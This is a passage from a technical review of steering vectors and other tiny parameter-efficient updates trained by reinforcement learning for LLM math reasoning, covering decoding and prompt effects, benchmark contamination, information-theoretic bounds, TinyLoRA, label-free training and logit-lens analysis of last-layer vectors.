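The base scores in the last table come from greedy decoding, while the trained models sampled at temperature 1. Sinii and colleagues took this convention from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. It gives the base model an advantage, but the difference between the scores then reflects both training and the change in decoding method. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods, so we can compare the fractions of the gain recovered.

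| Decoding | Base | Vectors | Full | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling for all three | 14.3 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 97% |
| Greedy for the base, sampling for the others | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 95% |
| Greedy for all three | 24.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 | 84% |

With greedy decoding, the share of the gain that the vectors recover drops from 97% to 84%, mostly because they fall further behind full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning gains 2.2 points from the switch while the vectors lose 0.3, so the gap between them grows from 0.9 points to 3.4. The higher base score accounts for little of the drop.

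That wider shortfall comes almost entirely from the three smallest benchmarks. With greedy decoding, the vectors trail by 8.3 points on AMC23, 6.7 on AIME24 and 2.2 on AIME25, and by about 1 point on each of MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The first three have only 40, 30 and 30 problems, so those gaps amount to about six problems in total. If we average only the other three, R is 96% with greedy decoding and almost 100% with sampling. The 84% figure therefore probably understates how well the vectors do.

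Sinii and colleagues report error margins of 0.2 to 0.5 points for the trained models' average scores. These margins measure how much the same trained model's score varied over three evaluation seeds. They don't include the variation from a new training run or a different set of competition problems, which could be larger.

The base model's sampled scores on the six benchmarks average 15.6, not the 14.3 that Sinii and colleagues report. Perhaps they used more samples for the reported average than for the separate AIME and AMC scores. The separate scores give an R of 96%, so the discrepancy has little effect on R.

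The decoding method matters more for interpreting the gain itself, because greedy decoding raises scores without any training. With sampling throughout, the vectors add 28.6 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. Switching the untrained model to greedy decoding adds 10.5 points, more than a third as much. With sampling, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 11.7% before training and 25.8% with the vectors, a gain of 14.1 points. Greedy decoding alone raises the untrained model's score to 21.5%, an increase of 9.8 points, or about 70% of the vectors' gain.

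A large part of the gain may come only from less erratic sampling. This helps anyone who has to sample, but it doesn't mean the model has learned more mathematics.

R for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 96% when all the scores come from sampling and 88% when the base model decodes greedily. The poster's scores for the same model and the same mix of decoding methods imply 100% instead of 88%. They differ by only a few tenths of a point, but the gain is less than 5 points, so small differences change R noticeably. We can't calculate R with greedy decoding throughout, because Sinii and colleagues' greedy results repeat the vectors' sampled scores digit for digit, including the error margins, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

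### Answer format and prompt templates

The base scores near 1% in the first experiment are unlikely to reflect arithmetic ability alone, since the checker accepts only boxed answers and a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Training could therefore raise accuracy a lot just by teaching the model to answer the question and box the result.

Sinii and colleagues don't report how many of the failed solutions had a correct answer in the wrong format, so we can't subtract the part of the gain that comes from learning the format. If, for example, Llama-3.1-8B could already solve 50% of the GSM8K problems when the format didn't matter, the vectors would have recovered 77% of the remaining gain rather than 92%. With the vectors, the base version scores only 4 points higher than the instruction-tuned version does before any of this training.

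The scores on MATH after training on GSM8K also suggest that much of the gain is general. Vectors trained on grade-school problems gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 47.2 points on competition problems, and vectors trained on competition problems gave it 49.9, so the easier data brought 95% of the gain. The figure is 90% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 104% for Llama-3.1-8B and 87% for its instruction-tuned version. Word problems about shopping and wages seem unlikely to teach competition algebra, but they could easily teach a model to work in steps, finish the solution and box the answer.

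Full fine-tuning behaved differently on Llama. When trained on GSM8K, the base version gained only 60% as much on MATH as it did when trained on MATH itself, and the instruction-tuned version gained 71% as much. Those models seem to have learned something from the competition problems that they didn't learn from grade-school problems. The vectors also recovered the smallest share of the gain in this experiment, 80%, on the base version of Llama trained and tested on MATH. The vectors may capture the general part of the gain well and miss some of what is specific to harder problems, but two models are not enough to establish that.

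Liu and colleagues studied the role of the prompt directly. A prompt template is fixed text that surrounds every question. They compared three options with greedy decoding:

- the R1 template, which describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before it answers and marks off its reasoning with tags
- the Qwen template, which uses the markers of Qwen's chat format and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer
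- no template, so that the model sees only the question

The table sets Liu and colleagues' results for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B beside the greedy scores from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Untrained, Qwen template | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| Untrained, no template | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 |
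| T-Tech's base score | 52.2 | 12.3 | 18.6 |
| T-Tech's vectors | 79.1 | 33.9 | 42.0 |
| T-Tech's full fine-tuning | 80.1 | 34.9 | 43.2 |

The same weights score from 0 to 69% on MATH-500, depending on the text around the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the input most like its training data. T-Tech's base scores are close to those with the Qwen template, so T-Tech's prompt probably had an effect similar to the template's.

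Removing the template raises the untrained model's average score on these three benchmarks by 14 points, while T-Tech's vectors raise the base score by 24. A different prompt alone therefore gives the untrained model more than half of the vectors' gain. If we use the scores without a template as the base, R falls from 96% to 90%. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran separate evaluations with different limits on solution length. But the model is clearly sensitive to its prompt, since Sinii and colleagues themselves found that adding the word "To" after the prompt raises the untrained model's average by 10 to 11 points.

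Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning under each of the three templates. Before training, the model's average score on five benchmarks was 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with no template. With a suitable set of training problems, all three trained models reached about 40%. Their gains of about 32, 16 and 7 points therefore differed mainly because the starting scores did.

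Suppose vectors had taken this model to 38% in all three cases. R would be 94% with the R1 template, 87% with the Qwen template and 71% with no template, even though the vectors would be 2 points short of full fine-tuning each time. A recovery fraction therefore means little unless we also know how well the base model does with a prompt that suits it.

Which training problems worked well also depended on the template. With the R1 template, which fits this model badly, training on a narrow set of problems led to lower accuracy. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K gave the best final result of all the sets and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad template destroys ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, and that with a good template, training mostly reinforces correct behaviour the model already shows. The transfer from GSM8K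 to MATH in T-Tech's experiment is consistent with this, at least for the Qwen models.

Longer solutions and self-correction are less likely to be what the training adds. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "aha" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. R1-Zero used these phrases more often, but its solutions that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also traced part of the growth in length to GRPO, which normally divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a long wrong solution gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. When they removed the division, wrong solutions became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same.

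### Random rewards and benchmarks the model has seen

Even the reward may matter less than it seems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) cites several studies reporting that Qwen2.5 models improve on mathematics benchmarks when the reward is random or is given for wrong answers. The effect appears mostly in Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, and seldom in other models such as Llama.

The policy gradient from the first section makes this result surprising. If the reward is a coin toss, the advantage a is independent of the rollout y, and for each problem

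E[ a ∇ log π(y|x) ] = E[a] · E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = 0

because the expected value of ∇ log π is zero. Random rewards push the parameters around but give them no average direction. An improvement has to come from somewhere else, for example from the limit that GRPO puts on the size of each update, which doesn't affect likely and unlikely tokens equally. A reward for wrong answers does have a direction. It could still help if only solutions that present an answer in the required form can earn it.

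A model that improves under random rewards can't have learned the mathematics from them. So for Qwen2.5, a higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning, with vectors or with full fine-tuning, is not enough to show that the model learned from rewards for correct answers. A useful control would be to train the vectors with random rewards and compare their scores with those above. If the vectors still recovered most of the gain on Qwen2.5, the reward for correct answers would have contributed little.

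*Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that the underlying problem is contamination. Its analysis indicates that Qwen2.5 may have seen widely used benchmarks during pretraining, because its training data came from the web on a very large scale. The paper concludes that results for Qwen2.5 on contaminated benchmarks may be unreliable. This affects both of T-Tech's experiments. The MATH test in the first and MATH-500 in the second are both sets of 500 held-out MATH problems, and five of the seven models in the second experiment are Qwen2.5 models. The choice of Qwen2.5 was common at the time, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* describes earlier research on reinforcement learning from base models as focused mainly on Qwen2.5.

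Contamination could raise the recovery fraction as well as the scores. If a model memorized a solution during pretraining, later training only has to make the model more likely to reproduce it. Steering vectors don't change the weights that store the solution, so they could do this about as well as full fine-tuning. They might recover less of the gain on problems the model has never seen.

AIME25 provides a partial check on memorization, because the competition took place in February 2025, several months after Qwen2.5 was released. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved one of the 30 problems before training, five with vectors, and between five and six on average after full fine-tuning. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, unless very similar problems were already in circulation. Five solved problems are far too few for a reliable value of R, though, because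 solving one more or one fewer with vectors would change it by about 20 percentage points.

The Llama models are less open to this objection, but their evidence is weaker for other reasons. In the second experiment, the vectors recover nearly all of the instruction-tuned model's gain, but that gain is less than 5 points over its greedy base score. The base model gains the most in the first experiment, where it starts near 1% and format probably accounts for much of the improvement. On the harder benchmarks, the vectors recover 68% of its gain.

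New problems would give a cleaner measurement. *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduces RandomCalculation, a generator that produces arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty that no model can have seen. Researchers could test untrained, steered and fully fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on these problems, using the same decoding for all three and a prompt that suits the untrained model. Then neither memory nor a badly chosen base score could inflate the recovery fraction. Researchers would also need newly written competition problems, because arithmetic is only a small part of what MATH and AIME test.

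## Why so few parameters can be enough

Training about a hundred thousand parameters can recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning on billions of weights, and researchers have offered two explanations. The first is that a right-or-wrong reward may provide so little information per rollout that a small set of parameters can hold all of it. The second is that training a few parameters works well if the gradient for the whole network points partly along the changes those parameters can make.

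### How much a right-or-wrong reward can teach

The information argument comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025. In the policy gradient, each rollout y contributes G = aS, where a is the advantage and S is ∇ log π(y|x). The training program can compute S without knowing whether the answer was right, so anything the update conveys about right and wrong has to come through the single number a. The data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation can add information to its input, then gives

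I(G; R | history) ≤ H(a)

Here R is the reward function, which the model doesn't know in advance, and "history" stands for the current model and all training so far. The left side is the number of bits that one update reveals about R. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable it is. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the entropy of a right-or-wrong reward is

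H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is 1 bit when the model's probability of success is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.9, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The advantage also depends on the other rewards in the group, but 16 rollouts produce only 16 rewards, so they provide at most 16 bits.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example solutions token by token, which gives it far more information to absorb than reinforcement learning does. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit per token, so a 500-token solution contains about 500 bits. Memorizing the solution would require storing all of them, but learning the general method could require far fewer.

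In one experiment, the company trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each, which provide at most 320,000 bits of information. Rank-1 LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. With the best learning rate the company found for each method, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on both GSM8K and MATH. The company chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data makes it harder to tell what a model learns during reinforcement learning.

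By the same count, steering vectors have less room for the information from training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* uses batches of 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, so 300 steps produce 614,400 rollouts, which provide at most one bit each. The vectors for Llama-3.1-8B have 131,072 parameters. Earlier experiments cited by Thinking Machines Lab found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the vectors would hold 262,144 bits, less than half the upper bound. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they take up 2.1 million bits, but a network is unlikely to use all of them.

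The bound therefore doesn't prove that the vectors have enough room, but it does show that the reward supplies far fewer than the billions of bits that full fine-tuning could store. The true amount is probably well below the bound, because many problems are too easy or too hard to give a full bit per rollout. A reward also adds little information if earlier rewards already made it predictable, as when an unboxed answer fails after hundreds of rollouts have shown that unboxed answers fail.

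Besides having enough capacity, the parameters must be where they can affect the output. A hundred thousand parameters in a part of the network that hardly affects the output would have the same capacity as the vectors but do nothing useful. The bound also doesn't limit how much a model's behaviour can change, since a single bit can decide between two very different ways of writing a solution.

### Reasoning with 13 parameters

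Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that still works. Rank-1 LoRA was too large for this, so they designed a smaller variant, TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, W = UDVᵀ, which splits the matrix into separate directions and orders them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest two and computes

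W′ = W + U D (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

Here U, D and V contain only those two directions, and the P's are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so changing one number can change matrices throughout the network. As with LoRA, the effect depends on the input.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in two ways, with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on solutions.

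| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues explain the difference from reinforcement learning with a version of the information argument. In reinforcement learning, only the features of a solution that lead to a correct answer correlate with the reward. Over many rollouts, the signal from these features adds up and the rest cancels out. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't indicate which parts of a solution matter, so the model has to fit the wording as well as the method.

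However, the supervised model learned from solutions it hadn't written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results. The advantage of reinforcement learning could therefore come from the reward, the source of the solutions, or both.

The result also shows how loose the upper bound is. The GSM8K run used about 7,500 problems, with four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, or about 90,000 rollouts. At one bit per rollout, the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The final update consists of thirteen 16-bit numbers, so it can hold at most 208 bits, about 0.2% of that total, yet accuracy rose by 15 points.

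The significance of the 15-point gain depends on the starting score. The untrained model scored 76% in this experiment. For their second experiment, Morris and colleagues took comparison figures from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where the untrained model scored 88.2%. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 91.8% in that experiment. Much of the 15-point gain may come from adapting to the prompt or answer format. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

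That second experiment used harder problems from MATH for training. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest update | About 200 parameters | About 100,000 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
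| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 43.7 (196) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

With 13 parameters, the instruction-tuned 7B model recovers 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and with 196 it recovers 87%. The 13-parameter result varies by benchmark, from all of the gain on GSM8K to about three quarters on MATH-500 and only 11% on the university-level problems in Minerva. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs more parameters, recovering 29% of the gain with 196 and 80% with 100,352, the number in a full set of steering vectors for Qwen2.5-7B. The full fine-tuning scores come from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between the two groups' runs.

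Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and they mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance.

### Training vectors without the answers

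A reward can be useful even if it contains no outside information about which answers are right. In *Label-free steering*, the model generates 32 to 64 rollouts for each problem, and each rollout gets a reward of +1 if it agrees with the majority answer and −1 otherwise. Because the model's own rollouts determine the reward, outside information about the true answer can enter only through the rule for extracting an answer from the text.

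The method depends on the majority being right. Vakada, Li and Ji write Δ for the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, the chance that the majority among G rollouts is wrong is at most

(K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

where K is the number of possible answers. With 64 rollouts, ten possible answers and a Δ of 0.5, this is 0.3%. With a Δ of 0.2 the formula gives 2.5, which is no limit at all on a probability. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more rollouts only make the training program more certain to reward it. This happened in a test with images. After training on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions about pictures, a vision-language model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photo.

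Vakada, Li and Ji trained bias vectors for 200 steps on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and tested them on the same problems. They compared the vectors with LoRA of several sizes, full fine-tuning, and ReFT without its bias term, all trained on majority votes. The scores are averages over three training runs, with greedy decoding except for the majority vote.

| Method | Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
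|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one solution | 0 | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Untrained, majority vote | 0 | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| ReFT without bias | 100,352 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 100,352 | 69.3 | 78.8 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.0 million | 73.9 | 77.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 20.2 million | 75.6 | 75.7 |
| Bias vectors | 100,352 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 77.0 | 83.8 |

The vectors raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45.9% to 76.67%. Full fine-tuning raises it to 77.0%, so the vectors recover 99% of the gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they recover 85%.

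The second row shows self-consistency, which samples many solutions from the untrained model and takes the most common answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone adds 27.5 points, or 89% of the vectors' gain. For this model, then, the vectors mostly make a single greedy solution about as reliable as a vote over many samples. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training gains 14 points more than voting. Training can exceed the initial vote because the majority answers can improve as the model does.

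The vectors were trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so they might have adapted to those problems specifically. To check this, Vakada, Li and Ji applied the finished vectors to 4,500 other MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-7B kept 80% of its gain and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept nearly all of it, so most of what the vectors learned was general. The held-out test didn't include full fine-tuning, so we can't calculate a recovery fraction for these problems.

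When both methods were rewarded for matching the correct answers to the 500 test problems, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 77.0% to 87.9%, while the vectors stayed at about the same level, at 75.5%. That lowers the recovery fraction to 70%. Full fine-tuning had 200 steps to learn the test answers, so part of its extra 11 points is probably memorization. A hundred thousand parameters could store 500 short answers many times over, so if memorization does explain the difference, lack of capacity didn't stop the vectors from doing the same. They add a constant shift that is identical for every problem, which makes it hard to link each problem to its own answer.

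The reward source may matter less than the training data. Vakada, Li and Ji also reproduced the T-Tech method, using known answers to train a vector on 40,000 DeepScaleR problems. Under identical test conditions on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the vector trained with known answers scored 75.6% and the label-free vector scored 72.0%, although only the label-free vector had trained on the test problems.

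### Equal budgets, unequal results

Three methods in the table each have 100,352 parameters, yet their scores on Qwen2.5-7B range from 67.0% to 76.7%, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. Vakada, Li and Ji propose that it depends on how much of the full gradient a method can follow.

Write w for all the parameters of the model, including the biases, and g for the gradient of the expected reward J. Training only some of the parameters restricts the update to a subspace, and the projection P keeps the part of g that lies in it. They define the accessible gradient energy as the squared length of that part:

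E = ‖Pg‖²

Suppose a model has three parameters and its gradient is (3, 4, 0). The gradient's total energy, the sum of its squared entries, is 25. Training only the second parameter uses 16 of this, while training only the third uses none, even though both options train one parameter.

The improvement bound needs one assumption, that J is smooth: when the parameters move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. For any small step d this implies

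J(w + d) ≥ J(w) + g·d − (L/2)‖d‖²

Now take the restricted step d = ηPg, where η is the learning rate. Because P is an orthogonal projection, g·Pg equals ‖Pg‖², and so

J(w + ηPg) − J(w) ≥ η(1 − Lη/2) E ≥ (η/2) E  if η ≤ 1/L

The guaranteed improvement grows with E, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. For a bias vector, Pg is the sum over positions given in the second section, so the energy is high if the useful shifts at different positions in good solutions are similar, and low if those shifts cancel out.

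To test the idea, Vakada, Li and Ji trained nine vectors, each at a single layer and with 3,584 parameters. They measured the energy at every layer on the same 16 problems and compared it with the accuracy after training. The energies differed by orders of magnitude. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.917 (p = 0.0013), so ranking the nine layers by energy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

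This is good evidence that energy predicts which layers are worth training, but it comes from only nine layers, and both energy and accuracy could depend on something else that varies with depth. The theorem covers one small step of plain gradient ascent, while the experiments took 200 steps with a variant of Adam. Energy also depends on the units of the parameters. If we write a bias b as 10c and train c instead, the gradient becomes ten times as large and the energy a hundred times as large, although the model can reach the same states. Comparing energies across layers therefore makes more sense than comparing the energy of a bias with that of a LoRA matrix.

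The theory doesn't yet explain why the vectors beat LoRA with the same number of parameters, and the paper's test covers only biases. LoRA was also at a disadvantage in this comparison. To match the vectors' parameter count, Vakada, Li and Ji attached it only to the attention query matrices of 14 layers. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA on attention alone does clearly worse than LoRA on the MLPs, even with about the same number of parameters. LoRA also starts with its matrix B at zero, so the first update can't usefully change A. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the small LoRA still came within 0.7 points of the vectors, which is less than the variation between training runs.

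ReFT failed differently. On Qwen2.5-7B, its runs averaged 73.9% at their best step but fell to 67.0% by the end, with a standard deviation of 13 points. This budget was evidently enough to reach a good solution, but training didn't stay there. Vakada, Li and Ji used the same learning rate for ReFT as for the bias vectors, and a lower one might have kept it stable.

### Whether full fine-tuning also changes little

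If reinforcement learning needs only a small change to a model, it might make only a small change even when it can update every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

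They then repeated two of the training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals, with one scoring 72.2% on MATH-500 against the original's 69.8%. Over 90% of their weights also ended at the same values as the originals'. When two runs differed only in random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same in both, compared with 37% expected by chance.

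Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse changes mainly to training on text the model itself would be likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions also left most weights unchanged (91% in one model), while preference training on unfamiliar text changed nearly all of them. For the 13-parameter experiment, this suggests that supervised fine-tuning might need fewer parameters if the model learned from its own solutions.

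Later work traces much of the sparsity to rounding. Most training programs run the model in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% keep the same BF16 value. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its BF16 value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. They also cite a finding that the sparsity disappears when the whole run uses 32-bit numbers. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that, in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the sparsity appears when the program converts the weights to BF16 and not in the underlying 32-bit update.

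Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, even after accounting for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test of equality suited to BF16 and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The smaller learning rates typical of reinforcement learning could account for some of that difference. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes spread to more weights as training continues. It also finds that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning are almost orthogonal at the same layer, so two runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions.

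A sparse update can still be large. Five per cent of a model with 7.6 billion parameters is 380 million weights, nearly 4,000 times as many as the steering vectors have. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the change to a typical weight matrix has over 99% of the maximum possible rank, unlike the low-rank change that LoRA makes. But rank counts every direction with a non-zero change, however slight. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a rank-1 approximation of the weight changes captures most of the gain in three Qwen models, and that the change along this direction grows almost in proportion to the number of training steps. This result fits the direction explanation better than sparsity does, because it suggests that a few directions account for most of the improvement even though full fine-tuning changes many weights.

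### Where tiny updates fall short

The clearest negative result comes from *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* by Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025). They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They allowed solutions of up to 16,384 tokens in training and tested the model on six benchmarks, including two from difficult competitions, AIME and HMMT.

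| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| VeRA (trains scaling vectors around frozen random matrices) | 40.7 |
| Training only the layer normalization | 41.8 |
| IA³ (multiplies activations by trained vectors) | 22.3 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that there is an "expressivity floor", a minimum trainable capacity below which a model can't learn complex reasoning. This contradicts Thinking Machines Lab's finding that rank-1 LoRA matches full fine-tuning. That finding also held for Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a large set of harder problems, and in tests on AIME.

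I doubt that limited capacity explains all the results in the table. IA³ starts out identical to the untrained model, so if it only lacked capacity, it would have stayed near 40.5%. Its fall to 22.3% means that training made it worse. Yin and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00001 for all these small methods, and the only other values they tried were lower. The steering vectors of Sinii and colleagues needed learning rates up to 200 times higher than full fine-tuning did, so training may have barely changed the parameters of the smallest methods here. Some of the differences could also be noise. Full fine-tuning gained only 4.4 points, and LoRA scored higher at rank 16 than at rank 32, which suggests that a gap of a point or two may not be meaningful.

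Still, the result fits Morris and colleagues' finding that smaller models need more trained parameters, since this model is small. It had also learned to write long solutions before the experiment, so it had less to gain from a change of style or format. Yin and colleagues did not test additive steering vectors. Researchers would have to train these on such a model, with a learning rate suited to the vectors, to find out whether they have the same lower limit.

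Training can also fail to find a small update that would work. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) report that reinforcement learning with few trainable parameters often gives sub-optimal results because the reward is so sparse. They first train a teacher with no limit on its parameters, then use it to train a TinyLoRA student of a few kilobytes. The teacher gives the student feedback on every token instead of one reward per solution. Because the reward carries little information, a few parameters can hold what the model learns from it, but this may also make good values for those parameters hard to find.

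## What the vectors in the last two layers do

When every layer has a steering vector, it is hard to find out what each one changes in the model's solutions, because each acts on states that the earlier ones have already shifted. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues therefore trained one vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The last two layers are the easiest to analyse. A vector added after the last layer passes through only a normalization and the unembedding before the model chooses a token, and one added after the penultimate layer passes through just one more layer.

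### Three ways to examine a vector

The logit lens compares a vector s with the unembedding. For each token v, it takes the product of s with that token's row:

score(v) = w_v · s

A high score means that adding s should raise the token's logit. Long vectors get high scores with many tokens, so it helps to also look at the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures only how closely the two directions align.

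Sinii and colleagues leave out the normalization before the unembedding, so the score isn't the actual change in the token's logit. If normalization divided the hidden state by 10, a score of 42.5 would raise the logit by roughly 4.25 and multiply the token's odds by about 70. Without the division, the odds would be multiplied by about 3 × 10^18.

The second method avoids this problem by running the model with and without the vector on the same text and comparing the probabilities:

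Δp(v) = p(v | text, with s) − p(v | text, without s)

Δp includes the normalization and the softmax, and can vary by position. Sinii and colleagues first measured it on 256 prompts and later on 1,000.

Neither method shows which part of a layer the vector acts through to raise benchmark scores. To find out, the researchers used path patching, inserting the vector at only one point inside a layer and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same when the vector bypasses a component, the gain doesn't depend on that component's response to the vector.

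### The last layer and the first word

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector points towards the token "To", with a score of 42.5 and a cosine of 0.37. The second-ranked token, a closing bracket, has a cosine of 0.16. The match with "To" is not due to chance, since a random vector with the same number of dimensions would reach a cosine of only about 0.07 with its best match in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. But "To" accounts for only 14% (0.37²) of the vector's squared length, so the list of top tokens leaves most of the vector undescribed.

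The model adds the vector at every position, but the largest increases in probability are for "To" as the first word of the answer. The vector has little effect elsewhere because "To" is seldom a plausible next word in the middle of a solution, and raising the logit of an unlikely word adds little to its probability after the softmax. Every prompt also ends with the same template text, so the contexts at the start of the answer are similar during training, and the gradients from different problems can add up there instead of cancelling.

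Sinii and colleagues tested how much the word itself contributes by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and letting the untrained model continue. They did the same for Llama with "Step", the word its last-layer vector promotes most at the start. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

| | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
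| Untrained, first word supplied | 25.5 | 35.5 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| Last-layer vector | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector closes 51% of Qwen's gap to full fine-tuning. Starting every answer with "To", without the vector, adds 11.2 points, which is 74% of the vector's gain and 38% of the gain from full fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, it recovers 77% of the vector's gain. The rest of the vector's gain probably comes from later words, because the vector can't make more answers start with "To" than supplying the word does.

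The vector's gain is uneven across benchmarks. With greedy decoding, it recovers 83% of full fine-tuning's gain on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench combined, but only 41% on AMC23 and the two AIME sets. On AIME24 it adds about one point, while full fine-tuning adds 14. The three competition sets are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a better start helps most on problems the model can already nearly solve. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the vector scores less than 4 points above what Liu and colleagues got from the untrained model by removing its prompt template.

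The effect is much weaker in Llama. With sampling, the vector closes only 20% of the gap, and "Step" alone adds 1.7 points. With greedy decoding, the vector adds just 0.1 points, slightly less than supplying "Step" does. The vector's gain with sampling may therefore come mostly from less erratic word choice. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps because it stays active after the first word.

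The logit lens is less informative here too. The best match is "final", with a cosine of 0.12, followed by "Step" at 0.11, and most of the others in the top ten are variants of these two words. They would fit a solution in numbered steps that ends with a final answer, a format that an instruction-tuned model has probably already learned.

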